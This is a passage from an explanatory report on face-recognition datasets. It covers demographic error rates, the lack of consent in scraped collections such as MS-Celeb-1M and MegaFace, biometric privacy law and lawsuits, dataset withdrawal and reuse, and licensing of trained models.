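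In a search, the composition of the gallery matters too. Patrick Grother gives an example in *Face Recognition*, the slides for a talk in June 2026. The gallery has 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of one in 10 million. Assume that nobody falsely matches a person from the other group. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery, the expected numbers of false matches are:

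first group: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200

second group: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

The first group makes up only a fifth of the gallery but accounts for 96 per cent of the false matches. Adding more of its members to the gallery would increase that share, though adding them to the training set might reduce it.

### NIST's latest figures

Differences in false match rates between groups remain very large. On its web page, with tables from March 2025, NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. It sets a single threshold for each algorithm that gives an overall false match rate of three in 100,000. The page still lists a group's under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of the differences.

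Grother's slides show results for a March 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with the threshold set in the same way. The false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. An algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020 had low rates for Chinese faces, the same pattern NIST had reported a year earlier.

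Grother also reports search results, with each algorithm's threshold set to give about one false match per 500 searches for East European women. At that setting, one algorithm produced a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women, but only one in 1,300 for East European men.

Such large differences are not inevitable. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for a few of the identification algorithms, including one from Idemia. Grother now advises organisations to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups, and to ask developers to fix the problem.

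## Consent and the use of public photographs

Few of the people in the large face datasets agreed to be in them. FERET's volunteers signed release forms, but Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M, MegaFace and VGGFace2 contain photographs that were already online and were collected without asking the people in them. Defenders of this practice usually argue that the photographs were public, or that nobody could have asked so many people.

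### What consent requires

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to a stated use after being told what it is, with the right to withdraw. It has four parts:

1. Disclosure: the person learns what the photographs are for and who will receive them.
2. Free choice: the person can refuse without losing something important, such as a job or a visa.
3. A stated use: the agreement covers the purpose that the person heard about, and a new purpose needs a new agreement.
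4. Withdrawal: the person can have a change of mind later and get the photographs removed.

Permission to copy a photograph is separate from the consent of the person in it. Copyright usually belongs to the photographer or an agency, so the person pictured has no say in whether the photograph can be copied. In VGGFace's licence file, the Oxford group explains that it could not supply the images because they were under copyright, then places the same images under a Creative Commons licence. *VGG Face* traces one of the listed addresses to a stock agency's photograph of the comedian John Oliver and his wife. A licence from the agency would have settled the copyright, but it would not have meant that Oliver consented to being in the dataset.

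A Creative Commons licence is copyright permission that the owner gives to everyone in advance, on conditions. The current versions do not cover privacy or publicity rights. For *MegaFace Dataset*, another page from Exposing.ai, Adam Harvey checked the licences of all 3,311,471 Flickr photographs behind the MegaFace training set. Every licence required a credit to the photographer, and 69 per cent barred commercial use. The dataset credited nobody, which Harvey counts as 3.3 million violations for each commercial use. This is his interpretation, not a court's, and the licence conditions matter only where copyright law would otherwise forbid the copying. Full compliance would have meant adding the names of 48,383 account holders to a credits file, which would not have informed the people in the pictures.

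The fact that a photograph is public does not mean the person in it consented to its use. A photograph is public if strangers can see it without special permission, even if the person in it did not post it or expect strangers to see it.

### Five people in five datasets

The volunteers in the US government's Facial Recognition Vendor Test of 2000 come closest to meeting the definition. Raji and Fried quote the official report, which describes the people in the images as unpaid volunteers "who had been briefed on the purpose of their participation" and had agreed to take part. In one part of the test, three people walked repeatedly towards a camera while each company's system tried to recognise them. According to the report, published by NIST, an official explained the procedure to them at several meetings, where they also practised it. They suggested improvements, such as a metronome to keep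 their pace steady. After each company's test, the organisers deleted the images from its machine and wiped the free disk space, which helped confine the pictures to their stated use.

It is doubtful whether volunteers could withdraw in practice, because the organisers gathered the data anonymously to protect their privacy. Without names, it may be hard to find and remove one person's pictures. The test also reused unreleased FERET photographs. Whether the FERET volunteers had agreed to tests of commercial products depends on the wording of the forms they had signed four to seven years earlier.

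George W. Bush's inclusion in Labeled Faces in the Wild meets none of the four conditions. Few people would object, because press photographers took the pictures while he was at work as head of state, and the public has a strong interest in examining how such people appear. This reason for doing without consent depends on Bush's office and is much weaker for someone who was in the news once.

For *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey searched the Wikipedia descriptions of people in MS-Celeb-1M and found 798 journalists, with 69,219 images between them. Journalists need to be visible online to do their work, but agreeing to have a portrait beside an article is very different from agreeing to help train recognition software. Some people in Microsoft's dataset had publicly criticised surveillance, including the journalist Glenn Greenwald, with 86 images, and the filmmaker Laura Poitras, with 104.

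Guo and colleagues called everyone on the list a celebrity. They required that each person "have/had public attentions" but set no minimum number of web mentions, and more than 90 per cent of the million names appear in fewer than 30 documents. Someone named in a few conference programmes, a staff page and some old articles could have more mentions than most people on the list. The training set contains photographs of the 100,000 most mentioned people, but fewer than 100,000 people on the list appear in 30 or more documents, so even the training set must include some who do not.

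Guo and colleagues gave two main reasons for choosing celebrities. Recognising them serves a public interest, and the web has enough information about them to build a dataset that others can use and redistribute under licence. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer included in the dataset, rejected the celebrity label in a Financial Times report reprinted by BusinessDay: "I am in no sense a public person."

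Microsoft also published the other 900,000 names, without photographs. According to *Microsoft Celeb*, researchers at a joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime used names from the list to download about 7 million images of another 285,000 people. Someone could therefore end up in a training set because Microsoft published their name, even though it never distributed their picture.

For a photo of a child in a family's Flickr album, the person who chose the copyright licence was usually a parent, and sometimes a relative or another child's parent. Someone who uploaded a picture in 2005 could not have been told about a dataset that appeared more than ten years later, or how it would use the picture. A young child could not have given valid consent, and a parent can give permission only for a use they know about.

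People in government datasets usually know that an official is photographing them. But a visa applicant can refuse only by giving up the visa, and a person under arrest generally cannot refuse at all. Both may expect officials to use the picture to identify them, but testing or improving companies' software goes beyond that purpose. The government's authority to collect such photographs comes from the law rather than from consent.

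### How the standard declined

Raji and Fried argue that dataset makers paid less attention to consent as their need for data grew. Papers about early photography sessions often mention that the subjects had agreed to take part and to have their pictures distributed, and some describe a privacy policy written for the dataset. Distribution was also slow, since laboratories sometimes had to send the images on physical hard drives. Once researchers could collect and share pictures online, getting everyone's agreement became unmanageable.

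Some dataset makers tried partial substitutes for consent, such as distributing web addresses instead of images, requiring a signed agreement, or including only public figures. Others set up cameras in a café, on a campus or in a public square, which Raji and Fried describe as a "more subversive photo shoot". Attempts to correct a dataset's demographic composition could worsen the consent problem. For example, researchers added pictures of children to Labeled Faces in the Wild by searching for words such as "baby" and "kid". Raji and Fried object that datasets containing children's pictures rarely have even the parents' consent.

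The account is plausible, but the survey does not report how many datasets had consent in each period, so the size of the decline is unknown. A paper's mention of consent also does not show what the subjects were told or signed. Raji and Fried looked only at datasets still available online, so they may have missed careless early collections that nobody kept.

Governments already had photographs of people who had little choice about being photographed before the web made it easy for universities and companies to do without consent. Woodrow Bledsoe was using mugshots in 1964. NIST's 2002 vendor test used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people, drawn from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. That test came only two years after the one with briefed volunteers and five years before Labeled Faces in the Wild.

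### The press investigations of 2019

Most people in these datasets could not have known they were there until outsiders began searching for names. In April 2019 the Financial Times published an investigation by Madhumita Murgia, which The Irish Times reprinted as *Who's using your face?* The reprint describes how Jillian York, an American activist, learned that February from her friend Adam Harvey that he had found pictures of her in IJB-C, a US government benchmark.

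Harvey had spent years gathering more than 300 face datasets and had identified about 5,000 academic papers citing them. A passage quoted in *Who's using your face?* (2019), a blog post about the investigation, lists university campuses, markets, cafés, mugshots, Flickr and YouTube among the sources of the pictures. The Financial Times also reported that Microsoft researchers had worked with a Chinese military university. The resulting paper, which used MS-Celeb-1M, was about estimating a scene's lighting from the faces in it.

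Roberts reported in Fortune (*Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, 2019) that Microsoft had taken its face-recognition dataset offline by early June, although other people kept copies. In July, the New York Times article *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019) described dozens of databases that companies and researchers were compiling without the knowledge of the people in them.

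*How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (The New York Times, October 2019) followed one family, the Papas, whose old Flickr pictures had ended up in MegaFace. One of them told the newspaper that "generally you ask people to participate in research", a lesson from high-school biology. The article noted that the law did not require anyone to ask most of the Americans in MegaFace, but the Papas lived in Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law. Several lawyers and law professors thought that companies using the dataset could face huge liability, though no court had ruled on the question.

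The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained records of who asked to download MegaFace. *MegaFace Dataset* lists requests from Europol, the Turkish and Danish police, the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision and Hoan Ton-That, then head of Clearview AI, which sells a face search engine to police forces. The records are good evidence of who wanted the data, but they don't show what each organisation did with it. An engineer who only wanted to compare two algorithms would appear on the same list.

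The investigations are not independent. Harvey describes the work on MS-Celeb-1M as a joint investigation with the Financial Times and draws on Hill's records in the pages on MegaFace. But anyone with a copy of the datasets can easily verify the central findings by looking up the names and web addresses.

### The defence that the photographs were public

Researchers rarely set out this defence in full. A fair version would be:

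1. Anyone may look at an openly published photograph.
2. Using the photograph to train or test a recognition system does nothing to the person that looking does not.
3. A use that does nothing further to a person needs no further permission.

Conclusion: researchers may use openly published photographs without consent.

University ethics boards in the US apply federal regulations known as the Common Rule, which protects "human subjects". Someone the researcher does not interact with counts as a human subject only if the researcher obtains identifiable private information about them. A photograph on an open web page is usually not private in this sense, so a board can decide that a project using such photographs is not research on human subjects, or that it is exempt from full review. Neither decision means that the people in the photographs agreed to the project or that the board judged the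 finished dataset harmless.

Ethics review boards set conditions when researchers made their own recordings. Duke University's board approved a project to film people on campus, provided that the researchers filmed indoors and shared the data only on request. The university acknowledged in 2019 that they had filmed outdoors and put the data online for anyone to download. If the researchers had used existing video from the web, the board might not have set any conditions.

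A stranger who looks at a holiday picture usually learns only that some family went to the beach. Recognition software can connect the same face to other pictures, and so to a name, an employer or a protest march. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains the objection to this through "contextual integrity", the idea that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret.

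The dataset remains after training, often with names attached, and other people can use it to identify those it contains. A defender can fairly reply that training itself identifies no one and that the finished network holds no list of the people it learned from, but being in a training set may still make a person slightly easier to find. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) describes a test of a widely used network among more than a million distractors. The network ranked the right person first in 79.71 per cent of searches for people in its training data and 75.73 per cent of searches for others.

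A narrower defence covers officials in their public role. *Gender Shades*, for instance, tested commercial software on photographs of members of parliament. If the researchers had needed consent, politicians could have kept themselves out of a study that was plainly in the public interest. This argument justifies using Bush's photographs but not the Papas', and it would need a much stricter test of who counts as a public figure than inclusion in a list of a million names.

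### The defence that nobody could ask

The other defence accepts that consent would be desirable:

1. Accurate face recognition requires photographs of hundreds of thousands of people.
2. Researchers cannot ask that many people.
3. When asking is impossible and the risk to each person is small, researchers may proceed without consent.
4. The risk to each person in a face dataset is small.

Conclusion: researchers may build large face datasets without consent.

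The experiments with WebFace42M support the first premise, at least for systems that must work at very low false match rates. But benchmarks need far fewer people than modern training sets. IJB-A has only 500, so the size of training sets does not justify building a benchmark without asking the people in it for consent.

How feasible it was to ask for consent depends on the dataset. MegaFace's training photographs came from 48,383 Flickr accounts, an average of 68 per account, and Flickr lets users message one another. The account holders could not have consented for everyone in their albums, but they knew many of those people and could have asked them, or refused the use of the photographs. VGGFace2 has 9,131 people, mostly well known, and its makers spent three months just checking names. Writing to their agents and press offices would have been tedious but possible.

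The strongest argument against asking people for consent to use their photographs is that most would not reply. Silence is not consent, so the dataset would shrink. Those who agreed might also differ from those who did not, which could make its demographic composition even less balanced. These are real drawbacks, but a dataset with consent would still be possible, though smaller and slower to build. Researchers could instead pay volunteers, as some later projects did.

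Ethics rules accept a version of the third premise. Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. A committee that advises the US government on these rules has warned against judging practicability on convenience, cost or speed alone.

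Under EU data protection law, researchers who did not obtain personal data directly from the people concerned need not inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. They must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information they would have given each person. So a researcher who cannot ask a million people for consent in advance can still announce the dataset, let people search it for their own images and remove those who object.

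Researchers have often defended the fourth premise by pointing out that their work is non-commercial. Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M for "non-commercial research purpose only", but this clause offered little protection. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* notes that the research arms of many companies cited the dataset in published papers, and that their findings are hard to separate from improvements to their products. *Microsoft Celeb* names Canon, Hitachi, IBM, Megvii and SenseTime among the users.

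Being in a dataset also poses less risk than the finished system, which affects everyone it can recognise. A camera running software tested on IJB-C could recognise York even if the dataset had never included York's pictures. Requiring consent gives people a say over their own photographs, but whether police should search crowds for faces is a separate question, because a dataset made entirely with consent could support the same surveillance.

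### Biometric privacy law in the United States

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of a person's face geometry, it must inform them in writing, state the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release. These requirements closely match the first and third parts of the definition of consent. The law excludes photographs themselves, but judges have allowed claims over face scans that companies made from photographs. Victims can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a claim on behalf of millions of people can reach billions of dollars.

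The largest early case concerned Facebook's tool for suggesting whom to tag in a photograph. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the case proceed and held that creating a face template without consent, as the users alleged, would invade a concrete privacy interest. Fortune (2020) reported that the company offered $650 million to settle in 2020. That August another user sued over Instagram, alleging that the company had collected biometric data from more than 100 million people. A spokesperson called the suit baseless and said Instagram did not use face recognition.

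The Texas attorney general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that it had illegally collected biometric data and engaged in deceptive practices. *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the ‘most intimate data’* (Vanian, 2022) noted the similarity to the earlier Facebook case. Meta later settled for $1.4 billion. Both settlements ended the cases before a court had decided whether the company broke the law, although people often cite them as proof that it did.

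Other suits have concerned what counts as disclosure. In *Flora v. Prisma Labs*, users sued the maker of Lensa, an app that turns selfies into avatars. According to Knowing Machines, they argue that its privacy policy described the facial information Lensa collected in vague terms, without mentioning "biometric" data or "facial geometry". If they are right, a user could have accepted the policy without learning what the app did with their face.

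Illinois residents have also sued over research datasets, most notably IBM's Diversity in Faces.

### European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an ordinary photograph is personal data. It becomes biometric data, which has stricter protection, when someone processes it with technology that can identify a particular person or confirm their identity. One exception to this protection covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which may include photographs on a politician's own website but probably not a child's picture uploaded by an aunt. Another exception covers scientific research, subject to safeguards. Experts told the Financial Times in 2019 that Microsoft might have broken the GDPR by continuing to distribute MS-Celeb-1M after the regulation took effect in May 2018, but their suggestion was not backed by a regulator's finding.

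Regulators have ruled against Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs from the web for its search engine. The French authority fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, a US company, says it is not subject to EU law. The regulators rejected the idea that a company may turn any public photograph into biometric data. But a university that publishes a training set might successfully argue that its case is different, because Clearview sells searches that identify people.

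Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or enlarge facial-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the web or CCTV. The ban is narrower than this wording, which would seem to outlaw most of the datasets from 2014 onwards. The Act exempts AI systems made solely for scientific research, and the European Commission's guidelines treat a search for specific people or a defined group as targeted. The guidelines also exclude databases used to train or test models, provided nobody is identified. A company could argue that even a list of a million names, like the one behind MS-Celeb-1M, makes a collection targeted.

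The table separates the claims in four disputes from what a court or regulator has decided.

| Dispute | Claim | Outcome | Finding that the company broke the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's photo tagging, Illinois | Face scans without written consent | $650 million settlement | None |
| Meta, Texas | Illegal collection of biometric data | $1.4 billion settlement | None |
| Clearview AI, Netherlands | Unlawful database of scraped faces | €30.5 million fine | Yes, by the regulator |
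| Meta's NameTag, Illinois | Face data taken from users' photographs | Pending | None |

### The 2026 suit against Meta

The last of these cases began on 4 September 2026, when two parents, one from Illinois and one from California, sued Meta in federal court in Illinois on behalf of themselves and their children. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), allege that the company used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, a face-recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train the image generators Emu and Muse Image. They also allege that Meta obtained no informed written consent and published no policy on how long it would keep the biometric data.

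Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that the complaint covers people who appear in photographs but don't have accounts. Unlike users, who have at least accepted Meta's terms of service, these people may not have agreed to anything. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent these wider groups.

Accounts differ on where the face data that NameTag uses is stored. The plaintiffs' lawyers say it compares faces seen through the glasses with biometric information stored by Meta. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, citing Wired, describes a comparison with faceprints on the wearer's phone, in a database set up to receive updates from Meta. Meta has said it is not building a central face database. It calls the suit meritless and, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action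 lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026), says NameTag has not shipped to consumers. That does not address the claim about training, since a company can train a system on people's photographs without releasing it.

Meta has since asked a judge to dismiss what appears to be the same case. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, it argues that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the Illinois law, which does not apply to certain financial institutions, and that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photographs. Harvey could find York's pictures because outsiders could obtain and search IJB-C, but they cannot search Meta's private training data.

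## Provenance, copies and withdrawal

The provenance of a photograph in a dataset is the record of where it came from, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. A complete record for one photograph would hold:

- its web address, the date of download and the copyright owner
- the licence on that date, and whether the person pictured had agreed to the use
- how the dataset's makers decided who the person is
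- every crop, resizing and correction, and the software responsible
- the later datasets that took a copy, and any request to remove it

The MegaFace training set includes parts of this record. According to the University of Washington's download page, a file for each face gives the address of the full picture on Flickr, the position of the face and 68 points on it. The folder name includes the Flickr account number. The photographer's name and the licence are missing, but Adam Harvey later used the addresses to trace every licence.

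### Images, crops and links

| Dataset | What its makers distributed | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Images of 250 by 250 pixels | Open, no licence |
| CASIA-WebFace | Images | On application |
| VGGFace | Web addresses and face positions | Open |
| MegaFace training set | Cropped faces, plus addresses of the full pictures | On request, non-commercial |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Cropped faces | Non-commercial research |
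| VGGFace2 | Loosely cropped faces | Registered account |

The VGGFace2 entry is based on *VGG & VGG2*, a University of Central Florida page. Cropping removes most of the scene but keeps the face, which recognition software needs, so it does little to protect the person in the picture.

If a dataset contains only links, the photographs stay with their original host, and nobody can download one through its link after the photographer deletes it. Deleting a picture from Flickr has no effect on a crop that MegaFace has already distributed. The university could have released links alone, since its file of addresses and face positions takes up only 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 159 for the tightest crops. But deleting the original does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and links can still reveal who is in a dataset. *VGG Face*, for example, lists the addresses of John Oliver's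 pictures in a file with his name on it.

Links stop working over time. About two years after VGGFace's release, Shi, Otto and Jain (2017), in *Face Clustering*, could retrieve only 2.2 million of its 2.6 million images. Some working links returned the placeholder image that a website shows when the original is gone, and these placeholders entered the dataset as people's faces. Shi and colleagues also found identical files with the wrong names. They removed the duplicates and kept 1.7 million images.

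The safest estimate of the decay is the first loss of 400,000 images, or 15 per cent. VGGFace originally contained many duplicates, so some of the other half-million images would have been removed even if every link had worked. Laboratories that downloaded VGGFace in different years trained on different photographs, so the fair comparisons that a public training set was supposed to allow are harder to make.

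### Datasets made from other datasets

A new dataset can reuse an older one's photographs or list of names. Its makers can also use a network trained on the older dataset to decide which new photographs to keep.

| Dataset | Source of photographs | Source of names | Training data of the networks used to filter or label it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Berkeley news collection | News captions | – |
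| YouTube Faces | YouTube | Labeled Faces in the Wild | – |
| MegaFace training set | Yahoo's Flickr release | None | VGGFace |
| VGGFace2 | Google | Freebase | VGGFace, CASIA-WebFace, IMDB-WIKI |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | MS-Celeb-1M | MS-Celeb-1M | Private (Face++) |
| WebFace42M | The web | IMDb and the MS-Celeb-1M list | MS1MV2, at first |

Cao and colleagues built VGGFace2 using networks trained on three earlier datasets. They used a VGGFace network to compute embeddings, from which a classifier identified images of the wrong person. They estimated head angles with a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, and ages with one trained on IMDB-WIKI, another collection of celebrity photographs.

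A wrong name passes to every copy whose makers do not check it. Omissions can pass on too, because a filter may reject correct photographs of one group more often than those of others. Suppose a group has a share *s* of the photographs, and the filter keeps a proportion *a* of the group's photographs and *b* of everyone else's. The group's new share is

*s*′ = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If a group makes up 10 per cent of a dataset, and a filter keeps 80 per cent of its photographs and 95 per cent of the rest, its share falls to 8.6 per cent. After three such filters it is 6.2 per cent. A network trained on the remaining photographs learns from fewer examples of the group, and may then be worse at filtering the next dataset. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) asks whether cleaning removed some groups from MS-Celeb-1M more than others, but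 does not measure it.

Datasets with similar sources also tend to contain the same people. Shi and colleagues combined VGGFace's 2,622 people with 10,533 from CASIA-WebFace and had 11,326 after merging duplicates. Assuming that nobody in VGGFace had lost all their pictures, about 1,830 people, or 70 per cent of VGGFace, must have been in both. The overlap is unsurprising because both datasets took their names from IMDb. If the duplicates had not been merged, each of these people would have counted as two in training.

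Overlap with a benchmark can also pass from one dataset to the next. Shi and colleagues relied on the original papers' claim that neither training set shared anyone with Labeled Faces in the Wild, so anyone CASIA-WebFace's name check had missed could be in their combined training set too. The problem is worse with Racial Faces in the Wild, whose photographs come from MS-Celeb-1M. A network trained on MS-Celeb-1M may have learned from the test pictures themselves unless someone removed them first.

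### Three withdrawals

Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website in spring 2019, after the investigations by Harvey and the Financial Times. Peng and colleagues date the removal to April, while Harvey's site gives May. Microsoft told the newspaper that the research challenge was over. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), it added that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left. It did not mention consent or ask anyone to stop using the data.

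Peng and colleagues nevertheless treat the removal as an ethical retraction, because it came so soon after the critical reports and because datasets are not commonly removed when a challenge ends. This is a reasonable inference, though Microsoft never confirmed it. The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, were much clearer when they withdrew it, asking researchers to stop using it and to delete their copies.

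MS-Celeb-1M was soon available elsewhere. *Microsoft Celeb* records that by 10 June 2019 people in at least nine countries were sharing a copy through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and that others had downloaded it 44 times. The Academic Torrents listing offers 91 gigabytes of aligned faces and 155 of unaligned ones, and its licence field is blank. Organisers from Imperial College London and InsightFace, a Chinese project, let anyone download 25 gigabytes of the faces for a competition that October. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset and described it as publicly available. They also released a smaller version of it.

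The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, explaining that the challenge had ended and that the platform would be too much work to maintain. Some later papers still describe the dataset as available, including *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023), which also misdescribes it as a dataset for training face detectors, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (November 2026).

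VGGFace2 is no longer available from Oxford either, according to *Beyond Real Faces*, which listed it and VGGFace as unavailable from their original sources in October 2025. The date and reason are less clear. In a discussion reposted as Lightrun's *how to get vggface2 dataset?*, a user reported in March 2022 that the download link led to an error page. This alone does not prove a withdrawal, because the link had also failed in 2018 and the administrator had repaired it. But Peng and colleagues had already described VGGFace2 as retracted in 2021 and attributed this to Harvey's investigation. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* says that nobody has disclosed the reasons and suggests privacy and legal concerns.

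Third parties still offer copies of VGGFace2. The Academic Torrents copy has 40 gigabytes of images and a list of people who also appear in VGGFace. Its licence field is blank, and the listing refers readers to the Oxford site for the terms. A Hugging Face listing includes a note from Hyper.AI, the Chinese company that was the main distributor of the MS-Celeb-1M copy.

### Use after removal

Peng and colleagues studied 946 papers that cite Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or datasets derived from them. DukeMTMC is the campus video collection that Duke University researchers withdrew in 2019. For DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which was also withdrawn, the team read about a fifth of the papers it had found and counted how many of the 2020 papers in that sample used the data.

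| What the 2020 papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| A network already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

Scaling this up to all the papers gives an estimate of about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M in the year after its removal. The true number is probably higher because the researchers could not find every derivative, but some of the projects must have begun before the removal. Most users did not work from the original files, so closing Microsoft's website would not have stopped them. Five derivative datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M images were still available.

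Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A later search in December 2022, reported in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four GitHub projects that used the dataset. This is weak evidence of a decline, since the later count came from simple Google searches.

Researchers were still using these datasets in 2025 and 2026. *TEMPER* labels VGGFace2's training images, and Dias and colleagues work with MS1MV3, a refinement of MS-Celeb-1M. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses MS1MV2, MegaFace and two other datasets to build a benchmark for software that hides people's identities. The paper acknowledges that the original collectors did not obtain individual consent. It releases no photographs or embeddings and offers to remove people on request.

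Two leading computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution researchers against using retracted data. It is unclear how far this warning extends to datasets derived from retracted ones. *Beyond Real Faces* lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable but MS1MV2 as available, although MS1MV2 is a cleaned selection of the same photographs.

There is also a case for keeping withdrawn datasets. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose name is on Microsoft's list of a million people, argue that researchers need to be able to study datasets that everyday systems learned from. Researchers needed copies to count the duplicates in MS1MV3 and the women in MS1MV2. This argument supports controlled access for people who examine datasets, but not an open download for anyone who wants to train a new system.

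### Licences in practice

Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from distributing the dataset or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues still found eight derivative datasets. They checked the terms of seven, and four kept the non-commercial condition. When Microsoft closed the website, the licence disappeared with it, and the researchers could find the text only in a web archive.

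Of the 21 GitHub collections of trained networks, three restricted commercial use, nine had licences that permitted it and nine had no licence. The paper's summary table counts 18 with commercial licences, but its appendix contradicts this. A missing licence does not give permission, because copyright reserves the owner's rights by default, but it also gives users no notice of Microsoft's original condition.

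Labeled Faces in the Wild never had a licence. A notice added to its website in 2019 warns against using the benchmark to judge commercial products, but the notice has no legal force. By then companies were submitting most of the new results. Commercial systems produced 41 of the 49 results added after 2016, up from 3 of the 38 added before 2014.

MegaFace had stricter terms, which limited the data to non-commercial research and education and also bound a researcher's employer if it was a company. Users were responsible for any legal claims arising from their use of the data, including copyright claims. The university could end a researcher's access at any time, but the terms did not require anyone to delete files they already had.

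### Trained models

Deleting a photograph does not change the weights of a network that has already been trained on it. To be sure of removing the influence of Ana's pictures, the engineers in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla would have to retrain the network from scratch without them. Someone who has downloaded only the weights cannot do this.

Nearly half of the 2020 uses of MS-Celeb-1M that Peng and colleagues found were of networks trained on it, and 20 of the 21 GitHub collections were still available. The legal position of such networks is unclear. The researchers found 14 online discussions about whether a company may use a network trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, most of them about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. A representative of PyTorch, a popular programming library, replied that the weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for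 commercial use" but could not give an official answer. One commenter said that almost everyone assumes data licences do not cover trained models, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient".

These comments are anecdotal, as Peng and colleagues say, but they point to a loophole. A company that trained its own network on ImageNet for a product would fairly clearly break the terms, but it can get much the same result without agreeing to those terms if it downloads a network that someone else has trained on the same pictures.

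In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photographs. The order applied only to Everalbum's own models. Microsoft and the University of Washington have no comparable power over networks that other people trained on their datasets. Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers state in the licence whether it covers trained models, and require permission for any derivative that isn't of an approved type. They also want any retraction notice to appear wherever a copy or derivative is available.

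### Funding and users

The VGGFace2 paper acknowledges support from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, under the same contract number listed for the earlier VGG Face dataset. IARPA therefore supported both training sets, and its Janus programme produced the IJB benchmarks on which Cao and colleagues evaluated VGGFace2.

The acknowledgement in the VGGFace2 paper shows that the agency helped pay for the research, but not that it chose the people or photographs. The acknowledgement also includes the usual statement that the conclusions are not the government's. Someone who finds the dataset through Academic Torrents may never learn about the funding, because the listing reproduces the paper's abstract but not its acknowledgements.

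*MegaFace Dataset* traces a longer history of sharing and reuse. The researchers who prepared Yahoo's Flickr release included staff from Lab41, part of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. According to The New York Times, In-Q-Tel was later among the organisations that downloaded MegaFace. The Chinese company SenseTime funded MegaAge, a derivative for studying age, and other researchers made TinyFace, for low-resolution pictures, and DiveFace, for reducing bias. A Chinese patent document from 2018 reproduces some of MegaFace's pictures. Patent documents are meant to stay public, so those faces may remain visible long after the photographs have gone from Flickr.

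Nobody can compile a full list of a dataset's users from published papers. Peng and colleagues examined how papers refer to 38 datasets, none of which had a permanent identifier. Only 6 of 60 sampled papers said where to get the data, and in 42 of 446 cases they could not work out which dataset a paper had used, or whether it had used one. One paper mentions "a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M" but cites only the original dataset, which has several cleaned versions.

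*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that dataset creators answer a standard set of questions about each dataset and publish the answers with it. It acknowledges that this takes extra work and that nobody can foresee every use or misuse. A datasheet describes the collection as a whole, so people who want to know how their own photograph got into a dataset would still need a record for that photograph.

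## Collecting diverse faces with permission

Datasets of pictures of paid volunteers now cover dozens of countries, but the largest described here has fewer people than Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers who wanted to add a missing group usually collected more photographs from the web instead, which was quicker and cheaper but repeated the original consent problem.

### Adding people by scraping

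*Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation*, a 2017 paper, found only 209 people aged 20 or under in Labeled Faces in the Wild and describes how its authors added more young people. They found about 5,000 promising pictures through Google Images, ran the Viola-Jones face detector on them, and deleted false detections and most of the faces that looked older than 20. The paper reports that the enlarged dataset, LFW+, has 15,699 images of about 8,000 people.

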